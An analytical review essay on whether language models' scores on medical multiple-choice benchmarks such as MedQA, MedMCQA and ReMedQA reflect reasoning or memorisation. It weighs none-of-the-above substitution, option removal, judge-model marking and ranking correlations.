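The Polish study replaced some correct options with "None of the answers is correct" to make guessing harder. Other researchers have used the same change, a none-of-the-others substitution, to find out whether a model reasons or has only memorised answers. In the question about the baby's foot, for example, they would replace "reassurance" with "None of the other answers". The brace and the two operations would still be wrong because the foot is still flexible. A test-taker who has worked out that the baby needs no treatment should reject those three options and choose the new one, but a model that has only memorised "reassurance" would no longer find it among the options.

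### The test on MedQA

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA, replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", and had a clinician check that this was now the correct choice. Sixty-eight questions passed. They argue that a model that reasons should score as well on the altered questions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. Six models answered both versions of each question, with a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

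Every model did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The other four lost between 26.5 and 38.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in Llama 3.3 70B, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that clinical use should be limited to supporting roles with human oversight.

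The test has only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop is a net loss of six. The published confidence intervals don't help much because they seem to come from a different version of the test set. Every limit matches a whole number of questions out of 74, not 68. But Llama lost 26 questions, far too many to be due to chance. It is harder to tell what caused the drops.

### Ranking the options and rejecting them all

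To answer the original ALS item, a test-taker only has to rank SOD1 above the other four options. Once "None of the other answers" replaces SOD1, the test-taker has to decide that SMN1 is wrong and not just second best. This is harder, especially when the stem asks what is "most likely".

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* advises against "none of the above" in questions that involve judgement. When that option is the right answer, a candidate has to compare each of the other options with every answer that isn't listed.

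Sometimes the substitution makes another option defensible. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about what to call an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and the other options are a zygote, a blastocyst and an embryo. Without "a fetus", "an embryo" is a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before. Only 68 of the 100 altered MedQA questions passed the clinician's check, so a study that makes the substitution automatically could mark many defensible answers wrong.

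Wang and colleagues also tried the substitution on the questions from their yes/no experiment, which each model had already answered correctly as multiple choice. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had some success, but the other models consistently failed to choose "None of the above". This fits the researchers' idea that a model picks the least incorrect option. Such a model could rank the options on sound medical grounds and still have no clear standard for rejecting all of them.

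Failing to flag that the right answer is missing would be a serious weakness in a hospital, where a doctor may give a model three possible diagnoses and leave out the correct one. But this weakness differs from memorisation, and a developer would need a different remedy for it.

### People lose marks too

Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors or students, so their study can't show how far the score of a person who reasons would fall. Research on exams suggests that the fall could be large. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The argument that a lower score shows a model isn't reasoning would apply to those students too.

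The students lost almost 20 points, more than either reasoning model and less than the other four models. The comparison is loose because the students answered different questions and started from a much lower score, but it suggests that a drop of 10 or 15 points is not evidence against reasoning, while a drop of 38 points probably needs some further explanation.

Simply including "none of the above" as an option matters less. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* describes a study of 20 college-level tests in which questions with this option were only slightly harder on average, and about as good at separating strong students from weak ones. Models show a similar pattern. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, and scores fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the right option. When it replaced a wrong option, the models ranked almost the same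 as on the original questions.

The drop was also much smaller in mathematics than in business ethics, probably because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then see that it isn't listed. Medicine has questions of both kinds. A drug dose based on body weight can be calculated exactly, while choosing the best next step for a patient with chest pain requires weighing the alternatives.

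### Does a large drop mean the model had seen the question?

The method Bedi and colleagues used comes from Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), whose *None of the Others* claims that the method separates reasoning from recall and memorisation. They tested it on 13,346 questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 from a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been published. If the models had been relying on memorised test questions, the substitution should have lowered their scores on MMLU and made little difference on the unpublished exam.

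On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exam. The loss was therefore nearly as large on questions that the models are very unlikely to have seen. The seven-point difference may come from memorised MMLU questions, but the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also expected smaller losses on translated questions, which models are less likely to have seen than the originals. They report finding this, but their average losses were slightly larger on the translations. On MMLU, the loss was 58.4% in the Spanish translation and 56.9% in the original English. On the Spanish exam, it was 50.2% in the English translation and 49.8% in the original.

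Some models did much worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 66% on the original English MMLU questions to 9% on the altered ones. A model that could no longer use a memorised answer and knew nothing else would guess, and would be right about a quarter of the time. A score of 9% means that the model was avoiding "None of the other answers". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models may learn not to choose this phrase because it is common in exams but seldom correct. They treat this as further evidence of memorisation, but learning to avoid a phrase is different from memorising the answer to a question, and it could hide knowledge that the model has.

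A training experiment supports this explanation. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions in which "None of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These are its MMLU scores before and after the more successful of two training methods.

| Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is a wrong option | 64.1% | 54.7% |

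The model's score on ordinary questions barely moved, so it hadn't learned many new facts. Its score doubled when "None of the above" was right, mainly because it had become more likely to choose that option regardless of whether it was correct. This also lowered its score when the option was wrong. Its average over the two altered types still rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, so it had also become somewhat better at identifying when the option was correct.

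The wording of the correct option also affects scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% when the correct option was "None of the above" and 13.4% when it was "Answer not found", although both versions required the same knowledge.

A model can also pass the test by recalling a single fact, without reasoning. In the question about meralgia paraesthetica, a test-taker who remembers the right nerve will see that it is missing and choose "None of the other answers". A model that had memorised "SOD1" as the answer to the ALS item could do the same when SOD1 was no longer listed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that nobody can answer the altered questions without a genuine understanding of the subject.

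The best evidence for using altered options is that reasoning models lose less accuracy on them. On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72% to 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%. The models were not told to reason step by step, so Claude may have had less opportunity to check each option. But the reasoning models also lost least in the MedQA test, where every model was told to do so. Checking and rejecting options one by one takes several steps, and models that are good at this have an advantage. The test may therefore measure how carefully a model checks options, which is useful, but a large drop in accuracy can't show that the model had memorised the answers.

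### Three assumptions about people who pass exams

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, combined the substitution with other changes. They began with three assumptions behind the use of multiple-choice exams for doctors: that candidates apply their knowledge instead of repeating a memorised answer, that they give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and that they notice when none of the options is right. For each assumption, Wen and colleagues made one change that kept most of the original context and another that removed more of it.

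| Assumption | Milder change | Harsher change |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates apply knowledge | Shuffle the options | Add options until there are 26, then shuffle |
| Same meaning, same answer | Ask whether a given answer is true or false, with the other options visible | Ask the same without the other options |
| Candidates notice a missing answer | Replace the right option with "None of the above" | Remove the right option and instruct the model to say if nothing fits |

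The study tested five large and three small models on questions from MedQA, MedBullets, MMLU and the *JAMA* clinical challenges. The large models received samples of 100 questions that all five had originally answered correctly. The small models received questions that all eight models had answered correctly.

Most large models kept their answers when the options changed position, although those without reasoning training had some trouble with 26 options. The small models changed their answers much more often. Every model made many mistakes when the right answer was missing, and most were right less than 40% of the time when "none of the above" appeared only in the instructions.

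Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers. They point out that these models did better on the true-or-false version than on the shuffled one, and infer that the models had the knowledge but weren't applying it.

Both steps have simpler explanations. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and picks A on the rest. It will get 62.5% of the questions right, and a fifth of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. If researchers keep only the questions it got right and shuffle the options, it will now get about 15% of them wrong, even though it hasn't memorised anything. Selecting questions that all eight models answered correctly makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The true-or-false comparison also doesn't account for the better odds of guessing between two answers, or for any preference for the word "true".

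Wen and colleagues did not test any people, but they concede that human answers aren't perfectly consistent. They would expect people to change their answers often, because of habits learned in exams, if "none of the above" were added to a question that still included the right answer. They still expect people to do well on the changes they tested, reasoning that people are better at solving problems than at retaining facts. That seems too optimistic when the right answer is missing, given the students who lost almost 20 points.

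They also note that their selection favours easy questions, which should make the models look more consistent than they are. This is a good reason to be cautious about using the results to predict how models would behave with real patients.

### Seven versions of the same question

A single altered version can't show whether a model is unreliable in general or just bad at that one change. In ReMedQA, Cocchieri and colleagues therefore presented each question in seven versions, using 3,154 questions from the same three benchmarks as their options-only test. One question asks which step a heart muscle cell needs most directly in order to relax. The correct option is calcium leaving the cell, and the three wrong options are ways for calcium or sodium to enter.

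| Version | What the model has to do | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Choose A, B, C or D | 90.6% | 88.9% |
| Fixed position | The same, with the right option always at D | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Select incorrect | Name the three wrong options | 90.1% | 82.2% |
| No labels | Write out the text of the right option | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| Open | Answer without seeing any options | 85.8% | 84.6% |
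| Roman numerals | Choose I, II, III or IV | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| None provided | Choose "None of the provided options" | 64.1% | 55.2% |

Cocchieri and colleagues then calculated two scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share for which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. A model that always chose "influx of sodium ions" for the heart cell question would raise its ReCon score but not its ReAcc score.

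GPT-5 mini had a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%, so it gave the same wrong answer seven times on at least 4.8% of the questions. This could happen if the model had learned something false or if the answer key was wrong.

A ReAcc of 58.0% looks poor beside the standard score of 90.6%, but any model that makes some mistakes will do worse when it has to be right seven times in a row. GPT-5 mini's average across the seven versions is 84.4%. If its mistakes in each version were independent of its mistakes in the others, the share of questions with seven right answers would be about

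0.844⁷ ≈ 0.30

The actual figure is almost twice that. The model tends to miss the same questions in every version, like someone who knows some topics but not others. So the result shows less instability than the gap between 90.6% and 58.0% suggests.

ReAcc also has a ceiling. The questions that a model gets right in all seven versions are always a subset of those it gets right in the hardest version, so

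ReAcc ≤ the lowest of the seven accuracies

GPT-5 mini's lowest accuracy was 64.1%, when the answer was missing, so its ReAcc could not exceed 64.1% even if it made no mistakes elsewhere. Its actual ReAcc was 58.0%, about nine-tenths of that maximum.

When Cocchieri and colleagues left out the version with the missing answer, GPT-5 mini's ReAcc rose from 58.0% to 72.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 45.6% to 68.4% and overtook the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had been more than eight points ahead. A ranking by ReAcc therefore depends heavily on the version that most clearly changes the task. Some questions in that version may also have no clearly right answer after the substitution, like those the clinician rejected in the smaller MedQA test.

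Replacing the letter labels with Roman numerals is a useful check on the memorisation theory because it leaves the text of every option in place. A model that had memorised "efflux of calcium ions" could still find it. Yet GPT-5 mini fell from 82.5% to 67.8% on MedMCQA with this change alone, while Gemini's score barely changed. The drop can't come from a loss of medical knowledge or a missing memorised answer, so the model was presumably making some mistake with the labels. Similar mistakes could contribute to the drops in other versions.

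Medical training didn't make models more reliable. MedGemma 4B, which Google adapted for medicine, scored 64.6% on the standard questions, nine points above the general model it came from. With the right answer missing, it scored 5.9% and the general model 15.0%. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options must be right. MediPhi also did badly on this version, scoring 25.1%, although in the Polish study it had chosen "None of the answers is correct" so often that its score went up. How often it picks that option seems to vary with the wording, the language or the prompt.

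The prompts also differed. Only models without reasoning training received an explicit instruction to choose "None of the provided options" if no other option was correct. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 mini still did better, so their lead might be larger with identical prompts.

### Rebuilding the hidden question

Researchers can also look for signs that a model has memorised a question without altering its options. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models only the answer options for 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, and prompted them to write the missing question. The prompt also stated whether the options came from a licensing or an entrance exam. They then used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each new question tested the same thing as the original. This resembles the options-only test, except that the model must write the question instead of choosing an answer.

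Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, 9.3%. If a model's exam score depended on questions it remembered, the model should do much worse on the ones it couldn't rebuild.

| | Questions the model could rebuild | Questions it could not rebuild | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With answer options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without answer options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

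Models did better on the questions they could rebuild, and the gap in percentage points doubled when they had to answer without options. This may be because scores with options are close to the maximum and have less room to differ, rather than because memory helps more when there is no list to choose from. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones), which allow for this limit, are about 1.8 times higher for the questions a model could rebuild, both with and without options.

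A model can also sometimes rebuild a question it has never seen by inferring it from the options, as with the baby's foot. To check how often this happens, Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 120 rebuilt questions that the judge had accepted. In two separate runs, it rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. It rated another 10 as not testing the same thing as the original, so the judge had been too lenient with those. None of the 120 contained a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory. But the models had been prompted to write a minimal question without invented patient details, so they were unlikely to include such details anyway.

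A stronger check used 180 of the longer questions. The models were given the first half of each question and had to complete it, once with the benchmark's name and once without. If they had memorised the text, the name might have helped them reproduce it. On a text similarity scale from 0 to 100, the completions averaged 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without. Only 14 of 4,320 completions came close to the original wording. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation of most questions, although a model could have memorised which answer goes with a case without being able to reproduce the case's text.

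Difficulty could also explain why models did better on the questions they could rebuild. A question about a common disease with a well-known treatment is easier both to answer and to rebuild from its options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. The advantage therefore comes from differences between questions. Difficulty is the most likely reason, but exposure could have the same effect. If a question appears on hundreds of websites, all twelve models may have seen it, and comparing them with one another would not reveal any benefit from having seen it.

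The method is therefore only a proxy for memorisation, and it can both miss memorised questions and flag questions that weren't memorised. A model may fail to rebuild a question from four short options but recognise it from the patient's description. The score on questions that models couldn't rebuild was 81.0%, and these questions made up between 73% and 91% of the total, depending on the model. The questions a model can rebuild therefore can't account for most of its score, but it is unclear how many of the others the model had seen.

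## What happens when the options are removed?

Removing the options, rather than altering them, prevents a model from using any strategy that depends on a list, such as eliminating wrong answers, noticing the longest option or guessing the question from the choices. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets with and without the options. Because the questions were identical, a difference in score can't be due to one set being harder, as it could be in the GOLD comparison.

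### A drop of 31 points

The models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. These are the results for eight of the twelve, with drops calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
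| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options. They suggest that medical training makes models rely on the options more, because the scores of Google's two MedGemma models fell the most when the options were removed. They also argue that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, because the larger model from each provider led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them.

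All of this assumes that the free-text score measures what a model can do unaided. That depends on how the answers were marked and whether the questions still had one right answer without the options.

### How a judge model marked the answers

A program that counts shared words can't mark medical answers well, because an answer can share most of its words with the right one and still name the wrong drug. On the French exam questions in *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on word overlap, but o3 scored well above DeepSeek-R1 when a judge model marked the answers.

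Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge. For each of about 31,000 answers, it received the question, the text of the correct option and the model's answer, and returned a verdict with a short reason. Among answers that repeated an option word for word, the judge accepted all 3,892 that matched the correct option and rejected all 482 that matched a wrong one. A veterinarian then reviewed 50 verdicts and agreed with 49. In the remaining case, the judge had accepted an answer that named DNA damage in general, although the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA, and the veterinarian called that verdict borderline.

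These checks show that the judge can tell whether an answer matches the key. They are much weaker evidence about whether a non-matching answer is medically wrong, because the reviewer also saw the key. Suppose a model answers the ALS item with "a C9orf72 mutation", which is reasonable when no options are given. The key is SOD1, so rejecting the answer would be consistent with the judge's instructions, and a reviewer comparing the answer with the key would probably agree with the rejection.

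The review was also small. The veterinarian found no mistakes among 25 rejections, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. The judge rejected roughly half of all answers, so errors at that rate would lower the average score by five or six points.

Other studies give more reason for care with judge models. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, found that judge models can match clinicians' agreement on free-text medical answers without showing the same caution. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, in *Who Judges the Judge?*, found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers were sensitive to which model had written the answer, which could distort a comparison between models even when the same judge is used throughout. The twelve-model experiment shows little sign of this sensitivity. In pairs of one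 accepted and one rejected answer from the same model, an automatic measure of meaning puts the accepted answer closer to the key 84% to 88% of the time for every model.

### How much of the drop is lost ability?

Some of the drop is just the loss of lucky guesses. With four options, the chance-corrected version of 82.3% is

(0.823 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.764

so guessing could account for about 6 of the 31 points. The remaining fall is from 76.4% to 50.9%.

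Models also lose points because some questions have no single answer without their options. In one MedMCQA item, the model must choose which of four options is not a way that bacteria in a biofilm resist antibiotics: a mechanical barrier, increased excretion of antibiotics, altered metabolism or adherence. Without that list, almost anything unrelated to resistance would be a correct answer.

When Cocchieri and colleagues built ReMedQA, they had GPT-4.1 screen out questions like this. It rejected questions that ask for exceptions, require comparing the options, or would have several right answers if the options were removed. About 1,200 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions failed, compared with 14 of the 1,273 from MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal drew their MedMCQA questions from the same 4,183 and did not screen them.

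A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions, a fraction *u* of the questions are unanswerable without options, and the model scores zero on those but loses nothing on the rest. Its free-text score would be *k*(1 − *u*). To account for the whole fall from 76.4% to 50.9%,

*u* = 1 − 0.509 / 0.764 ≈ 0.33

so a third of the questions would have to be unanswerable. The same calculation for each benchmark gives these shares.

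| Benchmark | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options | Unanswerable share needed | Share GPT-4.1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.0% | 59.3% | 29% | 1% |
| MedMCQA | 68.4% | 40.7% | 40% | 28% |
| MedBullets | 70.7% | 49.6% | 30% | Not screened |

By GPT-4.1's count, unanswerable questions could explain up to 19 points of the drop on MedMCQA but only about 1 point on MedQA. If MedBullets is like MedQA, they could explain about 8 points of the overall drop.

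But GPT-4.1 probably classified too many MedQA questions as convertible to free text. In the NBME experiment, physicians judged 29 of 100 licensing-exam items too ambiguous to mark fairly without options, even after rewording. One example of a convertible question in GPT-4.1's instructions asks what a trainee surgeon should do about an error being left out of an operation report. The options include disclosing the error to the patient and telling the senior surgeon that it has to be disclosed, and a sensible free-text answer could include both.

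The physicians' 29% rate of unanswerable questions happens to match the share needed to explain the MedQA drop. If that rate applied to all three benchmarks, unanswerable questions could account for up to 22 points overall. The real effect must be smaller, because a model will often give the expected answer to an ambiguous question. Guessing and unanswerable questions together leave at least 17 points of the 31-point drop unexplained using GPT-4.1's count, but could leave as few as 3 using the physicians' count.

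Without the answer options, medical students scored 15 points lower on a set of questions from which physicians had removed the ambiguous ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18 points lower on MedQA, which had not been screened for ambiguous questions.

### The same models with almost no drop

GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and MedGemma 4B were also evaluated on the ReMedQA tests. In the table below, the "screened" scores come from Cocchieri and colleagues, and the "unscreened" scores come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who ran GPT-OSS 120B in addition to their main twelve models.

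| Model and benchmark | Screened, with options | Screened, without | Unscreened, with options | Unscreened, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 91.8% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.8% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 62.0% |
| MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 65.7% | 73.0% | 85.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedMCQA | 76.6% | 69.8% | 75.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 70.8% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 34.5% |
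| MedGemma 4B, MedMCQA | 57.8% | 56.2% | 73.0% | 32.6% |

The two studies' scores for the GPT-OSS models are within about two points of each other with options, but 21 to 31 points apart without them. Screening can't explain this gap on MedQA, because it removed only 14 questions. The remaining differences between the studies are in how the questions were worded, how much the models wrote before answering and how the judges marked the answers.

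Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword each question, so that "Which of the following" questions became direct questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal only deleted the options.

The marking was also more generous in ReMedQA. One judge compared the answer with the original options and chose the closest in meaning. If none fitted, another judge decided whether the answer was a valid alternative. In one case, GPT-5 mini recommended antihistamine drops such as olopatadine for an eye allergy, and the judge matched this to ketotifen, a different drug that works in the same way. A judge given only "ketotifen" for comparison might have rejected the answer, although many doctors would accept either drug.

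Sometimes the marking was too generous. When several options are similar, the judge is instructed to choose the one that is "most precise and medically correct", so a vague answer could be counted as correct. One question depended on a picture that the model couldn't see, apparently of a young woman's nails. The model guessed that she had iron-deficiency anaemia. None of the options fitted this, but the judge that assessed alternative answers accepted it as valid.

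When Cocchieri and colleagues checked the marking, people agreed with 95.5% of 300 sampled matches between answers and options. A medical expert rated about 81% of 200 verdicts on unmatched answers as fully correct. Unmatched answers made up at most 10% of any dataset. These error rates look too low to explain the 21-point gap on their own. Neither team marked the other's answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from marking and how much from wording or the models' written reasoning.

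### Do small models and medical models need the options more?

The studies' results also differ for small models. Cocchieri and colleagues report that small models often did better in free text than on altered multiple-choice questions. The table shows average scores across MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. The "altered" column averages the five altered multiple-choice versions.

| Model | Ordinary multiple choice | Altered multiple choice | Free text |
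|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6% | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| Med42 8B | 65.4% | 53.7% | 72.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 46.1% | 69.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 64.2% | 52.4% | 73.1% |
| MediPhi | 62.6% | 50.0% | 72.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 43.4% | 67.5% |

Scoring higher in free text than on the altered multiple-choice versions means little, because some of those versions are hard by design and GPT-5 mini does too. Surprisingly, all six small models scored 5 to 12 points higher in free text than on ordinary multiple choice, while all five larger models scored 2 to 5 points lower.

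In ReMedQA, Llama 3 8B rose from 61.4% to 72.2% when the options were removed. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options interfere with small models' reasoning, but such negative cueing was uncommon in people. A model that can produce an answer should usually be able to recognise it in a list, so a gain this large is probably due partly to the marking. Weak models give more vague answers, and a strong judge that can see the options may fill in what is missing. Under the stricter marking, Llama 3 8B's successor, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 67.5% to 35.1% on MedQA.

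Removing the options had opposite effects on the gap between larger and smaller models in the two studies, which matters to a hospital that needs a small model. In ReMedQA, the gap falls from 23 points to about 12. In the other experiment, it widens from 10.1 to 13.4 points, though Nananukul and Kejriwal note that it widens only in percentage points and not in the odds of a right answer. A rough calculation from their average scores puts the larger models' odds at about 2.0 times the smaller models' with options and 1.7 times without. Their result therefore doesn't clearly show that multiple choice makes small models look better than they are.

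There are also reasons to doubt that medical training makes a model depend on the options. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question with the options and about 180 without, including the question itself, so it must have written almost nothing before answering in free text. Token use also fell by a factor of 9 to 11 for MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, compared with 1.3 to 4.4 for the other nine models. The three models with the largest drops in token use also lost the most marks, perhaps because they stopped working through the questions.

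Less reasoning doesn't explain the full effect of removing the options. Turning off Qwen 3.5 9B's reasoning mode lowered its multiple-choice score by only about 3 points, though doing so could matter more when there are no options to compare.

MedGemma 4B's score with options is also hard to explain. Nananukul and Kejriwal report 85.5% on MedQA, 20 points more than the 65.7% in ReMedQA, and the 40-point drop depends on that unusually high starting score. They accessed the two MedGemma models through a different provider from the other ten. They also had no general-purpose version of MedGemma to compare it with. ReMedQA includes three medical models and the general models they came from. Two of the medical models gained slightly more from free text than their general counterparts, while MedGemma 4B gained less.

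### Recognising an answer and producing one

A free-text question requires test-takers to produce the answer from memory, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires them to recognise it among the options. Someone who can't name the nerve involved in meralgia paraesthetica may still pick "lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh" from a list of four. Removing the options makes this question harder, but it still tests recall because it adds no step of inference.

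Without the options, a test-taker given the ALS vignette has to think of ALS and then of a gene. For a student who works through the signs, identifying the disease is part of the reasoning, but a model may recall it instead.

Free text can hide good reasoning. Suppose a model correctly infers ALS from the man's arm and leg but can't recall the name of a gene that causes it. With the options, it would probably recognise SOD1 and get the mark. Without them, it gets the same zero as a model that diagnosed a stroke. Here the multiple-choice version tests the inference better because it requires less recall. The free-text version could distinguish the two models only if someone also graded their reasons.

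Bazoge noticed that small DeepSeek models, when given a free-text question, often invented a set of options in their reasoning and then answered with a letter. Producing candidates and then choosing among them is close to how doctors are taught to draw up a list of possible diagnoses.

### Do patient cases suffer more than facts?

If switching to free-text answers mainly exposes weak reasoning, scores should fall more on patient cases than on factual questions. If it mainly exposes weak recall, scores on factual questions should fall at least as much. Comparing the drops on MedMCQA, which is mostly factual questions, and MedQA, which is mostly patient cases, gives a rough test.

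| Models and questions | Change on MedMCQA (mostly facts) | Change on MedQA (mostly cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, unscreened | −35.6 points | −28.7 points |
| Five larger models, screened | −6.5 points | −2.3 points |
| Six small models, screened | +1.0 points | +12.1 points |

Models did relatively worse on the factual questions in every comparison. The difference in the top row is weak evidence, because more of the MedMCQA questions are unanswerable without options and correcting for guessing shrinks the difference from 7 points to 3. The screened results are more convincing because GPT-4.1 had already removed the questions it classified as unanswerable, and all eleven models still did relatively better on the cases.

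Drops in accuracy on free-text questions therefore look more like a failure to produce facts than a failure to reason. But MedQA questions are also much longer, and the extra detail narrows down the possible answers and can cue a disease, much as a list of options does. So a small drop on these cases doesn't prove that models reason well about them.

In MediQAl, by contrast, the gap between understanding and reasoning scores seems to be wider on free-text questions than on multiple-choice ones. Bazoge collected 32,603 questions used to prepare for French medical exams, including 17,017 multiple-choice questions with a single answer and 4,969 free-text ones. GPT-4o labelled each question "understanding" or "reasoning", using the same approach as MedXpertQA, and a manual check of 858 labels found 8.4% clearly wrong. On average, models scored 3.9 points lower on reasoning than on understanding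 in single-answer multiple choice, and 7.5 points lower in free text.

| Model | Multiple choice, understanding | Multiple choice, reasoning | Free text, understanding | Free text, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 63.8 | 80.3 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 54.6 | 77.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 47.4 |

The wider gap is not enough to show that free text demands more reasoning, because the two formats differ in too many other ways. They use different questions. The multiple-choice scores are percentages of right answers, while the free-text scores are a judge's marks out of ten, rescaled to 100. The expert answers to the free-text reasoning questions are also about 60% longer than those to the understanding questions, so there are more details a model can lose marks for leaving out.

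Bazoge also made the multiple-choice test harder by removing every question that any of three small models could answer, but did not filter the free-text questions this way. The filter removed a larger share of the understanding questions than of the reasoning ones. Understanding questions make up 67% of the full multiple-choice set but, judging from the reported averages, only about 61% of the test. Losing the easiest understanding questions would narrow the gap between understanding and reasoning scores on the multiple-choice test.

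A fair test would ask the same questions, labelled as recall or reasoning, with and without options, and mark each answer as either right or wrong. MediQAl has the labels and both formats, but it uses different questions in each format.

### Do both formats rank models alike?

A hospital choosing a model may care more about how the models rank than how high they score. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats across 34 models. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. The questions came from a secure Chinese bank of 2,815 multiple-choice items, calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. Because the bank has never been public, the models are unlikely to have memorised it.

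The models also answered 141 free-text questions from a separate collection. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.829 when GPT-5.2 marked the free-text answers and at 0.831 when Baichuan-M3, a medical model, marked them. Both figures nearly match the 0.83 reported for medical students who answered identical cases in two formats.

Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that their multiple-choice scores reflect medical knowledge rather than exam technique. The result does make it unlikely that exam technique explains most of the differences between models. But it provides little evidence about reasoning, because the free-text questions came from the collection's "Medical Knowledge" section. A correlation also can't show how far scores fall, since it would stay the same if every model lost 30 points.

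The 34 models also varied enormously. On the full bank, the wider group of 38 models they came from ranged from 31.6% to 90.7%, and almost any medical test would separate the best of these from the worst. The correlation would be lower among models that a hospital might seriously consider. If their scores were spread half as widely, with the same scatter around the trend, it would fall to about

0.83 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.83² + 0.83² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.60

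This figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it doesn't directly compare the rankings. Nananukul and Kejriwal published scores for twelve models on identical questions with and without options, which makes that comparison possible. The rank correlation calculated from these scores is 0.91, and the top four models stay in the same order. Lower down, GPT-OSS 20B rises from tenth to seventh without the options and overtakes MedGemma 27B, which had scored almost nine points higher with them. This may be partly because MedGemma's answers become abruptly shorter in free text.

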